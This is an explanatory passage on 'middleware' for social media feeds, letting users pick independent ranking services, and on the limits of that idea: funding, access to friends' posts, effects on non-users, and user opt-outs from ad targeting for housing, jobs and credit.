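For feeds, an alternative is to let each user choose who ranks the posts. A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed this in 2020 and called it "middleware". The platform would still store posts and connect people, but independent services would compete to rank each user's posts. A church, a newspaper or a group of scientists could run one, and neither Facebook nor the government would decide for everybody. The social network Bluesky already lets users pick from feeds that other people have built.

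Middleware would let someone other than the network's owner choose the objective, but a ranking service still needs money. If it sells advertising, it will have the same reason as the platform to keep people scrolling. It also needs access to posts, including those of friends who never agreed to share them with the service, and the platform can cite their privacy as a reason to restrict access. Users who never choose a service will get the platform's default ranking.

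Letting users choose their ranking also helps them more than it helps non-users. Someone who wants less anger in her feed could choose a calmer ranking without leaving the network, but someone who enjoys angry posts could choose a ranking that shows him more of them. The people he then treats with hostility would have no say in his choice.

Imana and colleagues suggest giving users a similar choice over ads, by letting them switch off relevance predictions for housing, jobs and credit. User choice suits this harm better, because the person harmed by missing a suitable job ad is the user herself. But she never sees the ad she missed, so she may not know she has a reason to change the setting.
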